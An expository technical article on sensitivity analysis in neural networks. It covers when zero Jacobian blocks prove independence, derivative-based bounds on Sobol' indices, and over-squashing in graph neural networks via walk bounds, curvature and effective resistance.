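1. By Rademacher's theorem, a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere, so the block exists at almost every input.
2. Consider the lines along which only one component of $x_u$ varies. On almost all of them, the derivative is zero at almost every point.
3. A Lipschitz function of one variable changes by the integral of its derivative, a fact that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also relies on. The integral of zero is zero, so the output is constant along these lines.
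4. Any remaining line has lines arbitrarily close to it on which the output is constant. By continuity, the output is constant on it too.
5. Steps that change one component at a time, without leaving the domain, connect any two values of $x_u$ for the same values of the other inputs.

Step 4 is necessary because an exceptional set of zero volume can contain an entire line. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives the example $\max(x, y)$, which is differentiable almost everywhere in the plane but nowhere on the line $x = y$.

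The whole block has to be zero, because a single zero entry means only that one component of the output doesn't respond to one component of $x_u$.

### Why the conditions matter

Simple functions show what can happen without each condition:

| Output | Derivative with respect to $x_u$ is zero | A larger change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_u^2$ | at $x_u = 0$ | $x_u$ from 0 to 3: output from 0 to 9 | Only one point |
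| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u - 1)$ | for $x_u < 1$ | $x_u$ from 0 to 5: output from 0 to 4 | Only one region |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_u)$ | for $x_u > 1$ | $x_u$ from 2 to 0: output from 1 to 0 | Only one region |
| $x_u x_w$ | wherever $x_w = 0$ | at $x_w = 1$, $x_u$ from 0 to 3: output from 0 to 3 | Other input fixed |
| 1 if $x_u > 0$, otherwise 0 | everywhere except 0 | $x_u$ from −1 to 1: output from 0 to 1 | Output jumps |

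Zero sensitivity at one point doesn't even show that the output loses information about $x_u$. *Recoverability Is a Subspace Property* (Dong, Zeng et al., 2026) gives the example $c^3$, which has derivative zero at $c = 0$ but takes a different value for every $c$, so the input can be recovered exactly from the exact output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_u)$ to illustrate saturation, in which the output rises with the input until it reaches a ceiling, where the derivative is zero. The paper compares an input of 2 with a baseline of 0. Its method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line between the two and multiplies the average by the change in the input. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the result is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$,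 the whole change in the output. The method accounts for saturation in this comparison, but a result of zero still wouldn't prove independence, because positive and negative derivatives can cancel. They do so for $x_u^2$ with a baseline of −1 and an input of 1.

The derivative of the product $x_u x_w$ with respect to $x_u$ is $x_w$. When $x_w = 0$, this derivative is zero for every value of $x_u$, even though the product depends on $x_u$ whenever $x_w$ is non-zero. The mixed second derivative, which is 1 everywhere, reveals this dependence.

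Zero sensitivity at every possible input value proves that the input is disconnected only if the range of possible values has no gaps. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, consider an input that lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A differentiable function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap. Its derivative is then zero at every possible input value, even though its output depends on which interval the input is in.

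A domain in one piece can have the same problem. Let $x_u$ range from 0 to 3 and $x_w$ from −1 to 2, but suppose that values of $x_u$ from 1 to 2 occur only when $x_w$ is negative. The domain then has the shape of a U. On it, the output

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_w)\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_u - 2)\bigr]$$

has derivative zero with respect to $x_u$ everywhere. The bracket is 0 in the left arm and 1 in the right arm, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_w)$ is 0 along the bottom. But at $x_w = 1$, changing $x_u$ from 0.5 to 2.5 raises the output from 0 to 1. The only route between these two inputs inside the domain first lowers $x_w$ and later raises it again, and the output changes only while $x_w$ does. A Jacobian that a researcher evaluates only on realistic data could miss a dependence in this way, since features in real data often constrain one another.

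Continuity is not enough to replace the Lipschitz condition. Roustant and colleagues mention the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. It rises only on a set of zero volume, where it is infinitely steep. Ordinary networks don't behave like this, so jumps are the greater worry in practice.

### When one region is enough

Zero sensitivity throughout a small region proves that an input is disconnected if the network is a real-analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near every point. The hyperbolic tangent, the sigmoid and the exponential are analytic, and so is the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models use. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, so a network built only from these functions is too.

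The derivative of an analytic function is analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on an open set is zero throughout its connected domain. If an analytic network accepts all real inputs and $J_{vu}$ is zero throughout one small ball, then $J_{vu}$ is zero everywhere and the output is independent of $x_u$. If the output does depend on $x_u$, the inputs where $J_{vu}$ is zero have zero volume, so a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on one. An exact zero at one randomly drawn input would therefore practically prove independence.

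Rounding can make a computed derivative zero when the exact derivative is not. The derivative of $\tanh$ at 10 is about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, but in 32-bit arithmetic $\tanh(10)$ rounds to 1, so software that computes the derivative as $1 - \tanh^2$ returns zero.

ReLU networks don't have this property even in exact arithmetic. They are linear on each of many regions, so the Jacobian is constant within a region, and a zero at one point shows only that the input has no effect within that region. A network with 100 ReLUs can have up to $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive units, too many to check one by one. Higher derivatives don't solve the problem. At $x_u = 0$, the second derivative of $x_u^2$ is 2, which shows the dependence, but every derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u - 1)$ is zero there.

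*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) handles the kinks by replacing the network with a smoothed version, which averages the output over random noise in the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the smoothed $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u - 1)$ has slope 0.16 at zero, because the noise moves the input past the kink 16% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the slope is only 0.00003. The smoothed slope therefore reflects the network's behavior at nearby inputs, and the user chooses how near by setting the standard deviation. But smoothing averages signed slopes, which can cancel, so the smoothed $x_u^2$ still has slope zero at $x_u = 0$.

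### Paths that cancel

Even a proof of functional independence doesn't establish structural disconnection. Suppose a hidden layer copies $x_u$ into two components and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The two paths contribute 1 and −1 to the derivative, so the Jacobian block is zero at every input and the output is independent of $x_u$. But the hidden layer still contains $x_u$ in full, and changing one of the weights by 1% would give a derivative of magnitude 0.01.

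Sundararajan and colleagues point out that gradients depend only on the function a network computes, not on its internal design. They consider this desirable in a method for explaining predictions. But it also means that measuring the end-to-end Jacobian cannot distinguish the cancelling network from one with no connection to $x_u$.

Tracing the computation itself can establish that an input is disconnected. One can write a 1 wherever a layer lets one position affect another and a 0 elsewhere, then multiply these matrices across layers. Each entry of the product counts the paths between two positions, and since counts are never negative, they can't cancel, so a zero means there is no path. Balduzzi takes absolute values of Jacobian entries so that opposing influences still count as connections. This works for influences between different input-output pairs. In an end-to-end Jacobian, however,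 the paths between each pair are summed before the absolute value is taken, so they can still cancel.

### Tokens, routing and rounding

Language model tokens and the types of atoms in a molecule are discrete, so the derivative describes how the output changes as the input moves toward values between the possible ones. If each token is a whole number $x_u$, the output $\cos(\pi x_u)$ has derivative zero at every token, yet it alternates between 1 and −1 between consecutive tokens. The output $\sin(\pi x_u)$ has derivative $\pi$ or $-\pi$ at every token but is always 0. For discrete inputs, a zero derivative at every possible input is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the output to be independent of the input.

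Substituting tokens directly is a better test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 50,000 runs show whether the token at one position can affect a given output in a given text. The result doesn't carry over to other texts, and testing all pairs of tokens at two positions would take 2.5 billion runs.

Hard routing creates jumps inside the network. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, according to a score. The Jacobian describes how the output responds while the choice of experts stays the same, so it omits the jump that occurs when the choice changes. In some designs, each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole sequence. A later token can then displace an earlier one and change the earlier position's output, despite the causal mask. If nothing else connects the two positions, the Jacobian block between them is zero almost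 everywhere, even though the later token can affect the earlier output.

Quantisation, which stores numbers at low precision, turns a smooth function into a step function. If a network rounds $x_u$ to the nearest multiple of 0.1, raising $x_u$ from 0.04 to 0.06 raises the rounded value from 0 to 0.1, even though the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Training software often treats the derivative of rounding as 1 so that the network can learn. The Jacobian block it returns is then non-zero, but it isn't the derivative of the function the network computes.

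Floating-point arithmetic can produce false zeros through underflow, which happens when a number is too small for the format to represent. If each layer multiplies a derivative by 0.1, the true value after 50 layers is $10^{-50}$. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about $10^{-45}$, so the software returns zero. In the standard 16-bit format, eight such layers are enough to produce a zero. Repeating the calculation at higher precision helps identify these cases, because a zero caused by the architecture will remain zero.

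Conversely, rounding can keep the computed output constant even when the derivative is nonzero. For example, the output $1000 + 0.000001\,x_u$ has derivative 0.000001 with respect to $x_u$. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so the computed output is 1,000 for every $x_u$ between 0 and 1.

### Small but non-zero sensitivity

Where the architecture doesn't force a zero, trained networks usually have small sensitivities instead. Zheng, Dan and colleagues faced this problem in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (2019), where they used derivatives to learn which variables in a dataset depend on which. They fitted a function $f_j$ to predict each variable $j$ from the others, and measured the function's dependence on variable $k$ by the $L^2$ norm of its partial derivative with respect to $k$, which is the square root of the integral of the squared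 derivative. The function is independent of variable $k$ exactly when this norm is zero.

As stated, the test covers too few functions. It requires the square of $f_j$ to have a finite integral over all real inputs. A function that is constant along one direction can satisfy this only if it is zero almost everywhere. Integrating over a bounded box, or weighting the inputs by a probability distribution, solves the problem.

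For neural networks, Zheng and colleagues replace the derivative with the first-layer weights that multiply input $k$. If these weights are all zero, the network is independent of that input. They also prove that whenever a network is independent of input $k$, some network in which these weights are zero computes the same function, so requiring them to be zero does not reduce expressive power. A network with non-zero weights on an input can still be independent of it if their effects cancel.

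Exact zeros are hard to obtain by numerical optimisation. *On the Sparse DAG Structure Learning Based on Adaptive Lasso* (2022) reports that NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues later extended, and most of its successors produce many small false positives. NOTEARS removes them with a fixed threshold. Global sensitivity analysis can show what such a threshold means for the output.

Let $f$ be one number in the output, let $z$ stand for all inputs other than $x_u$, and suppose for now that $x_u$ is a single number. Draw an input at random, then replace $x_u$ with an independent second draw $x_u'$. The input's total share of the output variance, known as its total Sobol' index, is

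$$T_u = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x_u, z) - f(x_u', z))^2\bigr]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

It is 0 if $x_u$ has no effect and 1 if no other input has any, and it includes effects that $x_u$ has only in combination with other inputs. If the inputs are independent of each other, the mean-square derivative limits this share:

$$T_u \le \frac{C}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\right)^{2}\right].$$

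The constant $C$ depends on the distribution of $x_u$. It is $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for a uniform distribution on $[a, b]$ and $\sigma^2$ for a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved these two cases, and Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) extended the result to a large class of continuous distributions.

The proof uses the Poincaré inequality, which implies that a function with a small derivative stays close to its mean. For each fixed $z$, the mean square difference between $f$ and its mean over $x_u$ is at most $C$ times the mean square of the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_u$. Averaging over $z$ and dividing by the output variance gives the bound.

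Suppose an output has variance 1 and a mean-square derivative of 0.01 with respect to a standard Gaussian input. The input then accounts for at most 1% of the output's variance. If the input were uniform between 0 and 1, the limit would be about 0.1%. Changing the input's units doesn't change the bound, because $C$ grows with the square of the input's scale while the squared derivative shrinks by the same factor.

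The result extends to a whole block $x_u$ if its components are independent. If $C$ is the largest of their constants, the variance due to $x_u$, summed over the components of the output, is at most $C$ times the mean squared Frobenius norm of $J_{vu}$. This is a good reason to use the mean squared Frobenius norm to rule out influence.

The bound equals the true share of one half for a sum of two standard Gaussian inputs, an example from Roustant and colleagues, but it can also be very loose. Lamboni and colleagues tested it on a function with 20 inputs, only ten of which mattered. It matched the true share of 2.9% for one input, but was 798% for another whose true share was 16.5%. The second bound is uninformative because no share can exceed 100%. The bound was still small for inputs that didn't matter, at 1.4% or less for four of them.

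Weighting the squared derivative can tighten the bound. For $x_u$ uniform between 0 and 1, Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, multiply the squared derivative by $x_u(1 - x_u)/2$, which replaces $C$. If the output is linear in $x_u$, the weighted bound is exact, while the unweighted one is 22% too high. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) develops such weights for other distributions.

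Even when the bound shows that an input accounts for little variance, that input may occasionally have a large effect. An estimate of the bound from too few samples can also be too low. In one test by Kucherenko and Iooss, the estimated bound failed with fewer than 30 samples. The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs depend on each other, or if one input has a gap in its range like the one between 1 and 2 above. With a gap, no finite $C$ works, because the output can differ between the two sides while its derivative is zero on both. Discrete tokens have the same problem.

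High sensitivity, moreover, doesn't imply a large share. Take the output

$$f = x_w + 0.01 \sin(2000\pi x_u),$$

with $x_w$ standard Gaussian and $x_u$ uniform between 0 and 1. The sine completes 1,000 cycles but never moves the output by more than 0.01 from $x_w$. Its mean-square derivative is about 1,974, compared with 1 for $x_w$, so a ranking by sensitivity puts $x_u$ far ahead. Yet $x_u$ accounts for only 0.005% of the variance. The upper bound is correct but useless here, at 20,000%.

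Showing that an input does matter requires a derivative that doesn't average to zero. Kucherenko and Song prove that a Gaussian input with variance $\sigma^2$ and mean derivative $m$ has a share of the output variance of at least $\sigma^2 m^2/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. This bound holds for any input mean, although Kucherenko and Iooss object that the proof assumes a mean of zero and give a weaker bound for other means. Shifting an input by a constant changes neither its derivatives nor its share, so the proof also covers inputs with other means.

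## What makes sensitivity large or small in a graph neural network?

How strongly one node responds to another depends on both the network's weights and the graph. For many graph networks, sensitivity is at most the product of a factor for the model and a factor for the walks between the nodes. This upper bound explains why distant nodes often have little effect on each other, but it can't show that one node does affect another. The simpler graph measures that researchers derive from it sometimes lead to wrong conclusions about sensitivity.

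### A bound from weights and walks

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, study networks whose layers have the form

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \sigma\Bigl(c_r W_r^{(t)} h_v^{(t)} + c_a W_a^{(t)} \sum_u A_{vu}\, h_u^{(t)}\Bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU, which acts on each component, and the $W$ are trained weight matrices. The matrix $A$ has a positive entry for each edge. The constants $c_r$ and $c_a$ set how much a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors count, and $P = c_r I + c_a A$ combines them in one message-passing matrix. The bound follows in three steps:

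1. **One layer.** Suppose the slope of $\sigma$ is at most $c_\sigma$ and no weight is larger than $\omega$ in absolute value. Every entry of the one-layer block from $w$ to $v$ is then at most $c_\sigma \omega P_{vw}$. If vectors have $p$ components, the absolute values in any column of the block add up to at most $c_\sigma \omega p\, P_{vw}$.
2. **One path.** The largest column sum of a matrix product is at most the product of the largest column sums. A path through $L$ layers therefore contributes at most $(c_\sigma \omega p)^L$ times the product of the entries of $P$ along it.
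3. **All paths.** Multiplying $P$ by itself $L$ times adds up exactly these products over all paths from $u$ to $v$.

So

$$\lVert J_{vu} \rVert \le (c_\sigma\, \omega\, p)^L \,(P^L)_{vu},$$

where the norm is the largest column sum of absolute values. The influence score of Xu and colleagues adds up all the columns, so its bound needs one more factor of $p$.

In the three-node averaging network, the model factor is 1 and $(P^2)_{vu} = 1/6$, which is the exact derivative. Topping and colleagues had earlier proved a similar bound for networks with one number per node, but only for pairs of nodes whose distance equals the number of layers, where every path has to cross an edge at every layer. Di Giovanni and colleagues extended the result to wider vectors and any depth.

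A small bound guarantees that the sensitivity is small, but the sensitivity can also be small when the bound is large. In the earlier network whose two paths cancel, the sensitivity is 0 and the bound is 4. The gap can be enormous even without exact cancellation. For example, suppose a network has five linear layers with 256 components and independent random weights of variance 1/256, which roughly preserves the length of vectors. The largest weight in a layer is about 0.27, so the model factor is about 69 per layer and 1.6 billion over five layers. But the absolute values in a typical column of the product of the five weight matrices add up to only about 13.

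### A tree and a star

Averaging networks show the graph's part on its own, because their model factor is 1 and the bound is exact. Take a binary tree of depth 5, with 32 leaves, and let each node average its own number with its neighbours' numbers. Only one path carries a change at a given leaf to the root in five layers, moving up one level at each layer. The four nodes on the way each average four numbers: their own, their parent's and their two children's. The root averages three. The derivative of the root with respect to the leaf is therefore

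$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{768}.$$

In a star with the same 32 leaves around a centre, one layer is enough, and the derivative is 1/33.

Competition among 32 leaves explains only part of the difference, since each leaf's derivative could still be 1/32. In the star, the leaves' derivatives add up to 32/33. In the tree they add up to 1/24, because the average at every level also includes nodes nearer the root. Topping and colleagues give a larger value for a binary tree, 1/162 at this distance, because their average leaves out each node's own number. The root then averages two numbers, and the other nodes on the path average three.

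If nodes add numbers instead of averaging them, the raw derivatives no longer shrink, but the leaf's share of the influence on the root does:

| | Tree, five layers | Star, one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative, averaging | 1/768 | 1/33 |
| Share of influence, averaging | 1/768 | 1/33 |
| Derivative, adding | 1 | 1 |
| Share of influence, adding | 1/607 | 1/33 |

Adding layers to the averaging network eventually raises the derivative with respect to the leaf's input to 2/187, or about 1/94. By then, however, every node in the tree has the same derivatives with respect to the inputs, and hence the same output. Researchers call this convergence of node vectors over-smoothing. It can occur even when every input still affects every output.

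Di Giovanni and colleagues tested how well the graph factor predicts difficulty on a task where a network must copy a label from one node to another. They used three families of graphs: a ring, a ring with extra crossing edges, and a fully connected group of nodes with a path attached. With ten layers and a distance of 10, their formulas give graph factors of 1/38 for the crossed ring, 1/512 for the plain ring and about 1/7,240 for the group with a path. For four architectures, the tasks got harder in exactly this order as the distance grew. The number of layers can't explain the order, because at the same distance the same architecture could copy perfectly on one graph and do no better than chance on another.

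Wider vectors let a plain message-passing network copy labels farther, as the model factor suggests. But this factor is the same for every pair of nodes, so increasing it doesn't remove the advantage of nearby nodes.

### Curvature

The entry $(P^L)_{vu}$ has to be computed for each pair of nodes and each depth. Topping and colleagues looked for a property of single edges that would show where a graph obstructs messages. They based it on curvature, which in geometry describes whether paths that start out side by side converge or spread apart. Their balanced Forman curvature of an edge between $i$ and $j$ is

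$$\mathrm{Ric}(i,j) = \frac{2}{d_i} + \frac{2}{d_j} - 2 + \frac{2T}{d_{\max}} + \frac{T}{d_{\min}} + \frac{Q_i + Q_j}{\gamma\, d_{\max}}.$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of neighbours of the edge's two end nodes, $i$ and $j$, and $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the larger and smaller of these numbers. $T$ is the number of triangles that contain the edge, $Q_i$ is the number of neighbours of $i$ that lie on a four-node cycle that contains the edge and has no diagonals, and $\gamma$ is the largest number of these cycles through one node. The last term is zero if there are no such cycles, and the whole curvature is defined as zero if either end has only one neighbour.

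Triangles and four-node cycles that contain an edge raise its curvature because they provide other paths between its endpoints. An edge of an isolated triangle has curvature 3/2, an edge inside a square grid has 0, and an edge inside a binary tree has −2/3. The curvature is always above −2.

Topping and colleagues prove that edges with curvature close to −2 cause low sensitivity. Suppose an edge at node $i$ has curvature at most $-2 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is smaller than both $1/\sqrt{d_{\max}}$ and $1/\gamma$. Then more than $1/\delta$ nodes two steps from $i$ have an average sensitivity to $i$ over two layers below $(\alpha\beta)^2\delta^{1/4}$. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are upper bounds on the slopes of the update and message functions.

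The theorem covers few graphs. For a binary tree, $\delta$ would have to be at least 4/3 and also below 0.58, so the theorem doesn't apply to the standard example of over-squashing. If all inner nodes of a tree have the same number of neighbours, the smallest such number for which it applies is 17. Even then, the curvature bound is about $0.70\,(\alpha\beta)^2$, while the walk-based bound for the same nodes is about $0.003\,(\alpha\beta)^2$. Rewiring methods change a graph's edges before message passing. In *The Effectiveness of Curvature-Based Rewiring and the Role of Hyperparameters in GNNs*, Tori and Holst (2024) found that the edges curvature-based methods select on real datasets don't meet the theoretical criteria for bottlenecks.

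### Effective resistance

Curvature describes the immediate surroundings of an edge. Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, use a measure that takes in every route between two nodes. Treat each edge as an electrical resistor of one unit, and send one unit of current in at $u$ and out at $v$. The effective resistance $R_{uv}$ is the resulting difference in voltage. As a formula,

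$$R_{uv} = (e_u - e_v)^\top \Delta^{+} (e_u - e_v),$$

where $e_u$ has a 1 at node $u$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\Delta^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the graph Laplacian (the diagonal matrix of degrees minus the adjacency matrix).

In the three-node path, the resistance between the end nodes is 2, the length of the only route. A direct edge between them would lower it to 2/3, because current could take both routes. Multiplying $R_{uv}$ by twice the number of edges gives the commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes from $u$ to $v$ and back. For the three-node path this is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$.

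The connection with sensitivity comes from writing the resistance as a sum over walks of every length. If $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with each entry divided by $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, then

$$R_{uv} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \left( \frac{(\hat A^i)_{uu}}{d_u} + \frac{(\hat A^i)_{vv}}{d_v} - \frac{2(\hat A^i)_{uv}}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \right).$$

The first two terms describe walks that return to where they started, and the third describes walks between the two nodes. Resistance is therefore low when walks between the nodes carry nearly as much weight as walks that return. Combining this with a walk-based bound, Black and colleagues prove that

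$$\lVert J_{vu} \rVert \le (2\alpha\beta)^L\, \frac{d_{\max}}{2} \left[ \frac{2}{d_{\min}} \left( L + 1 + \frac{\mu^{L+1}}{1-\mu} \right) - R_{uv} \right],$$

where $\mu$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $\hat A$ other than the top one, and $\beta$ is at least 1. This works for any two nodes and any number of layers, and a higher resistance gives a lower bound.

The theorem excludes bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. Trees, stars and square grids are bipartite, and for them $\mu = 1$, which makes the bound infinite. *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring* (2026), which develops effective resistance for sheaves, a more general graph structure, still states the theorem with this exclusion.

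The bound can also be very loose where it does apply. On a ring of 11 nodes, two nodes five steps apart have zero sensitivity after four layers, because every path between them is longer than four steps, but the resistance bound with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ is about 358.

Di Giovanni and colleagues bound a different quantity from both above and below. At each layer, they take the difference between how sensitive $v$'s final vector is to its own vector at that layer and how sensitive it is to $u$'s. They do the same with $u$ and $v$ swapped, and add up the differences over all layers. If every path is equally likely to be active, the expected total lies between two multiples of the effective resistance between $u$ and $v$, apart from a term that vanishes with depth. So two nodes with high resistance remain relatively unresponsive to each other however many layers the network has. But the total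 includes differences at every layer, and it doesn't determine the size of the end-to-end block $J_{vu}$.

In fact, an added edge can lower both resistance and sensitivity. Take four nodes in a row, $z - u - w - v$, and let every node average its own number with its neighbours'. Now join $z$ to $w$:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective resistance between $u$ and $v$ | 2 | 5/3 |
| Derivative of $v$ with respect to $u$, two layers | 1/6 | 1/8 |
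| The same derivative, very many layers | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The new edge gives current another route from $u$ to $w$, so the effective resistance between them falls. But $w$ now averages four numbers instead of three, so it is less sensitive to $u$. Adding an edge can never raise an effective resistance, so anyone who uses resistance as a proxy for sensitivity will conclude that adding an edge never reduces sensitivity.

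### Depth and vanishing gradients

A deeper network has more paths between two nodes, but each path multiplies more weight matrices. Di Giovanni and colleagues prove that training gradients shrink exponentially with depth if $c_\sigma\, s\,(c_r + c_a)$ is below 1, where $s$ is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the weight matrices. If this product is 0.9, the exponential factor after 50 layers is about 0.005. They conjecture that, for a given graph and limits on the model's weights and width, there is a distance beyond which no number of layers would work, because a shallow network would suffer from over-squashing and a deep one from vanishing gradients.

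Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, argue that over-squashing depends on vanishing gradients as well as on how well the graph is connected, and that gradients can vanish after only a few layers. They examine the Jacobian of a whole layer, which contains the blocks for all pairs of nodes. Its singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks changes in different directions. For a linear layer that applies the normalised adjacency matrix and a weight matrix $W$, the squared singular values are

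$$\lambda_i^2\, \mu_j,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix and $\mu_j$ is an eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. Every $\lambda_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so the graph step can shrink a change but never stretch it. If each node averages four vectors, for example, independent random changes at all the nodes shrink to about half their size, just as the average of four independent measurements has half the standard deviation of one.

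For random weights with variance $\sigma^2/p$, the mean squared singular value for each $\lambda_i$ is $\lambda_i^2\sigma^2$. (Arroyo and colleagues state this for weights of variance $\sigma^2$, which leaves out a factor of the width.) The largest $\lambda_i$ is 1, so the graph step passes on one pattern across the nodes at full strength. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, this pattern is the same change at every node. The graph step alone therefore makes nodes alike without erasing their common value. Changes vanish entirely only if the weights and the activation function also shrink them.

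Arroyo and colleagues then consider layers that each multiply the size of every change by at most $1 - \varepsilon$ and turn an all-zero input into an all-zero output, as layers with ReLUs and no bias terms do. They prove that after $K$ layers, the length of the features is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^K$ times its original value, so all node vectors approach zero as layers are added. The sensitivity between any pair of nodes is also at most $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. With a factor of 0.9 and 40 layers, this bound is about 1.5%. Differences between neighbours vanish too, and so does the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences along edges, which is a standard test for over-smoothing.

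The evidence is a plot of the eigenvalues of layer Jacobians. Even a single layer of GCN, the plain message-passing network, has many eigenvalues near zero. Two other architectures, GIN and Gated-GCN, show a similar concentration near zero, which barely changes during training. But a layer with many small eigenvalues isn't necessarily a contraction, because a contraction has to shrink changes in every direction. The largest eigenvalues of GIN and Gated-GCN are much larger than those of GCN, so the proof of collapse may not apply to them.

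Experiments in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) support this caution. On a citation network, over 50 random seeds, the Dirichlet energy grew with depth in GIN and fell in GCN. Doubling GCN's weights made it grow there too. GCN's energy divided by the squared size of its features stayed nearly flat with either set of weights. With the original weights, GCN's vectors had therefore shrunk a great deal without becoming much more alike relative to their size.

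To counter vanishing gradients, Arroyo and colleagues add a memory to each layer. The new features are a fixed matrix $\Lambda$ times the old ones, plus the output of an ordinary graph layer. If the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ are close to 1, a change survives from layer to layer even when the graph layer would erase it. They combine this with "k-hop" aggregation, in which layer $k$ passes messages directly between nodes exactly $k$ steps apart. On synthetic graphs, they trained networks to predict the diameter (the greatest distance in the graph), the distances from one node to all others, and the eccentricity (each node's greatest distance to any other). The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so −2 means an error of 0.01:

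| | Diameter | Distances from one node | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| With memory | −2.43 | −2.82 | −2.25 |
| With memory eigenvalues near 1 | −2.44 | −3.59 | −2.26 |
| With k-hop aggregation as well | −3.08 | −3.60 | −4.27 |

The memory brought most of the improvement. Setting its eigenvalues near 1 helped noticeably on only one of the three tasks, so the results are stronger evidence for a direct path through the layers than for that exact setting. On a ring task where a network has to carry a label a long way, the best results required both k-hop aggregation and eigenvalues near 1, and performance fell as the memory decayed faster.

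Di Giovanni and colleagues had warned that enlarging the model factor could cause overfitting. Arroyo and colleagues reply that a good graph is useless if the signal vanishes along the way. Their tests on molecules partly support both views. Without eigenvalues near 1, average precision on Peptides-func fell from 72.1% to 61.4%, but the error on the related Peptides-struct task improved slightly, from 0.270 to 0.258. Preserving signals through depth seems to be more valuable when a task needs many layers.

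### Low sensitivity on a grid

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that "over-squashing" mixes up two kinds of bottleneck: topological bottlenecks, which are properties of the graph, such as a few edges that connect two large parts, and computational bottlenecks, which are properties of message passing on that graph. They define the size of the computational bottleneck for a node $v$ and $K$ layers as the number of walks of length 1 to $K$ that end at $v$, since every walk delivers a message. With five layers, a node inside a large square grid has a receptive field of 61 nodes, but 1,364 walks end at it.

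Low sensitivity doesn't imply a topological bottleneck. A grid has no narrow passage and its inner edges have curvature 0, yet in a GCN on a 10 × 10 grid, sensitivity fell as the number of layers increased. Wider vectors delayed the fall.

Topological bottlenecks vary in severity, and one common measure is the Cheeger constant. Each way of dividing the graph in two has a ratio, which is the number of edges cut divided by the number of edge ends on the side that has fewer. The constant is the smallest of these ratios. Cutting the 10 × 10 grid down the middle gives 10/180, or 1/18. Two groups of 50 fully connected nodes with a single edge between them have a constant of 1/2,451, so the grid is at least far from a severe case.

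The example also doesn't show that the number of walks caused the low sensitivity. With pure averaging on this grid, the derivative with respect to an inner node approaches 5/460, or 1/92, rather than zero as the number of layers grows. If sensitivity keeps falling well below that level, the weights and activation functions must be responsible, which fits the account of vanishing gradients. The effect of wider vectors also suggests that the model factor is responsible, because width is part of that factor.

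### Difficulty at a distance of two

*Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev et al., 2025) introduces a problem that gets harder as the graph grows, although the relevant nodes are always two steps apart. In this task, called Two-Radius, $n$ source nodes and $n$ target nodes are each connected only to one central node. Each source has an identifier and a label, and each target has an identifier and must output the label of the matching source. Two layers are enough in principle, but the central node's vector has to store all the source labels.

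Most graph measures don't change as the difficulty grows. The effective resistance between a source and a target is 2 for every $n$. The Cheeger constant is always 1, and the curvature of every edge is 0, because one end has only one neighbour. Mishayev and colleagues also note that Di Giovanni and colleagues' bound predicts no exponential decay here, because the number of layers stays at two.

But that bound does get smaller as $n$ grows. In an averaging network, the central node averages $2n + 1$ numbers and the target averages two, so the derivative of a target with respect to its source is

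$$\frac{1}{2(2n+1)}.$$

This is 1/42 for 10 sources and 1/802 for 200. The walk-based bound for an individual pair therefore reflects the crowding that resistance and curvature miss. Mishayev and colleagues measured the average gradient norm of a GCN's output, which decreased only slightly as accuracy fell. This average can stay steady while the Jacobian block between a target and its matching source shrinks. On a ring, by contrast, gradients and accuracy both fell sharply with distance, even though fixed-size vectors are enough to solve that task.

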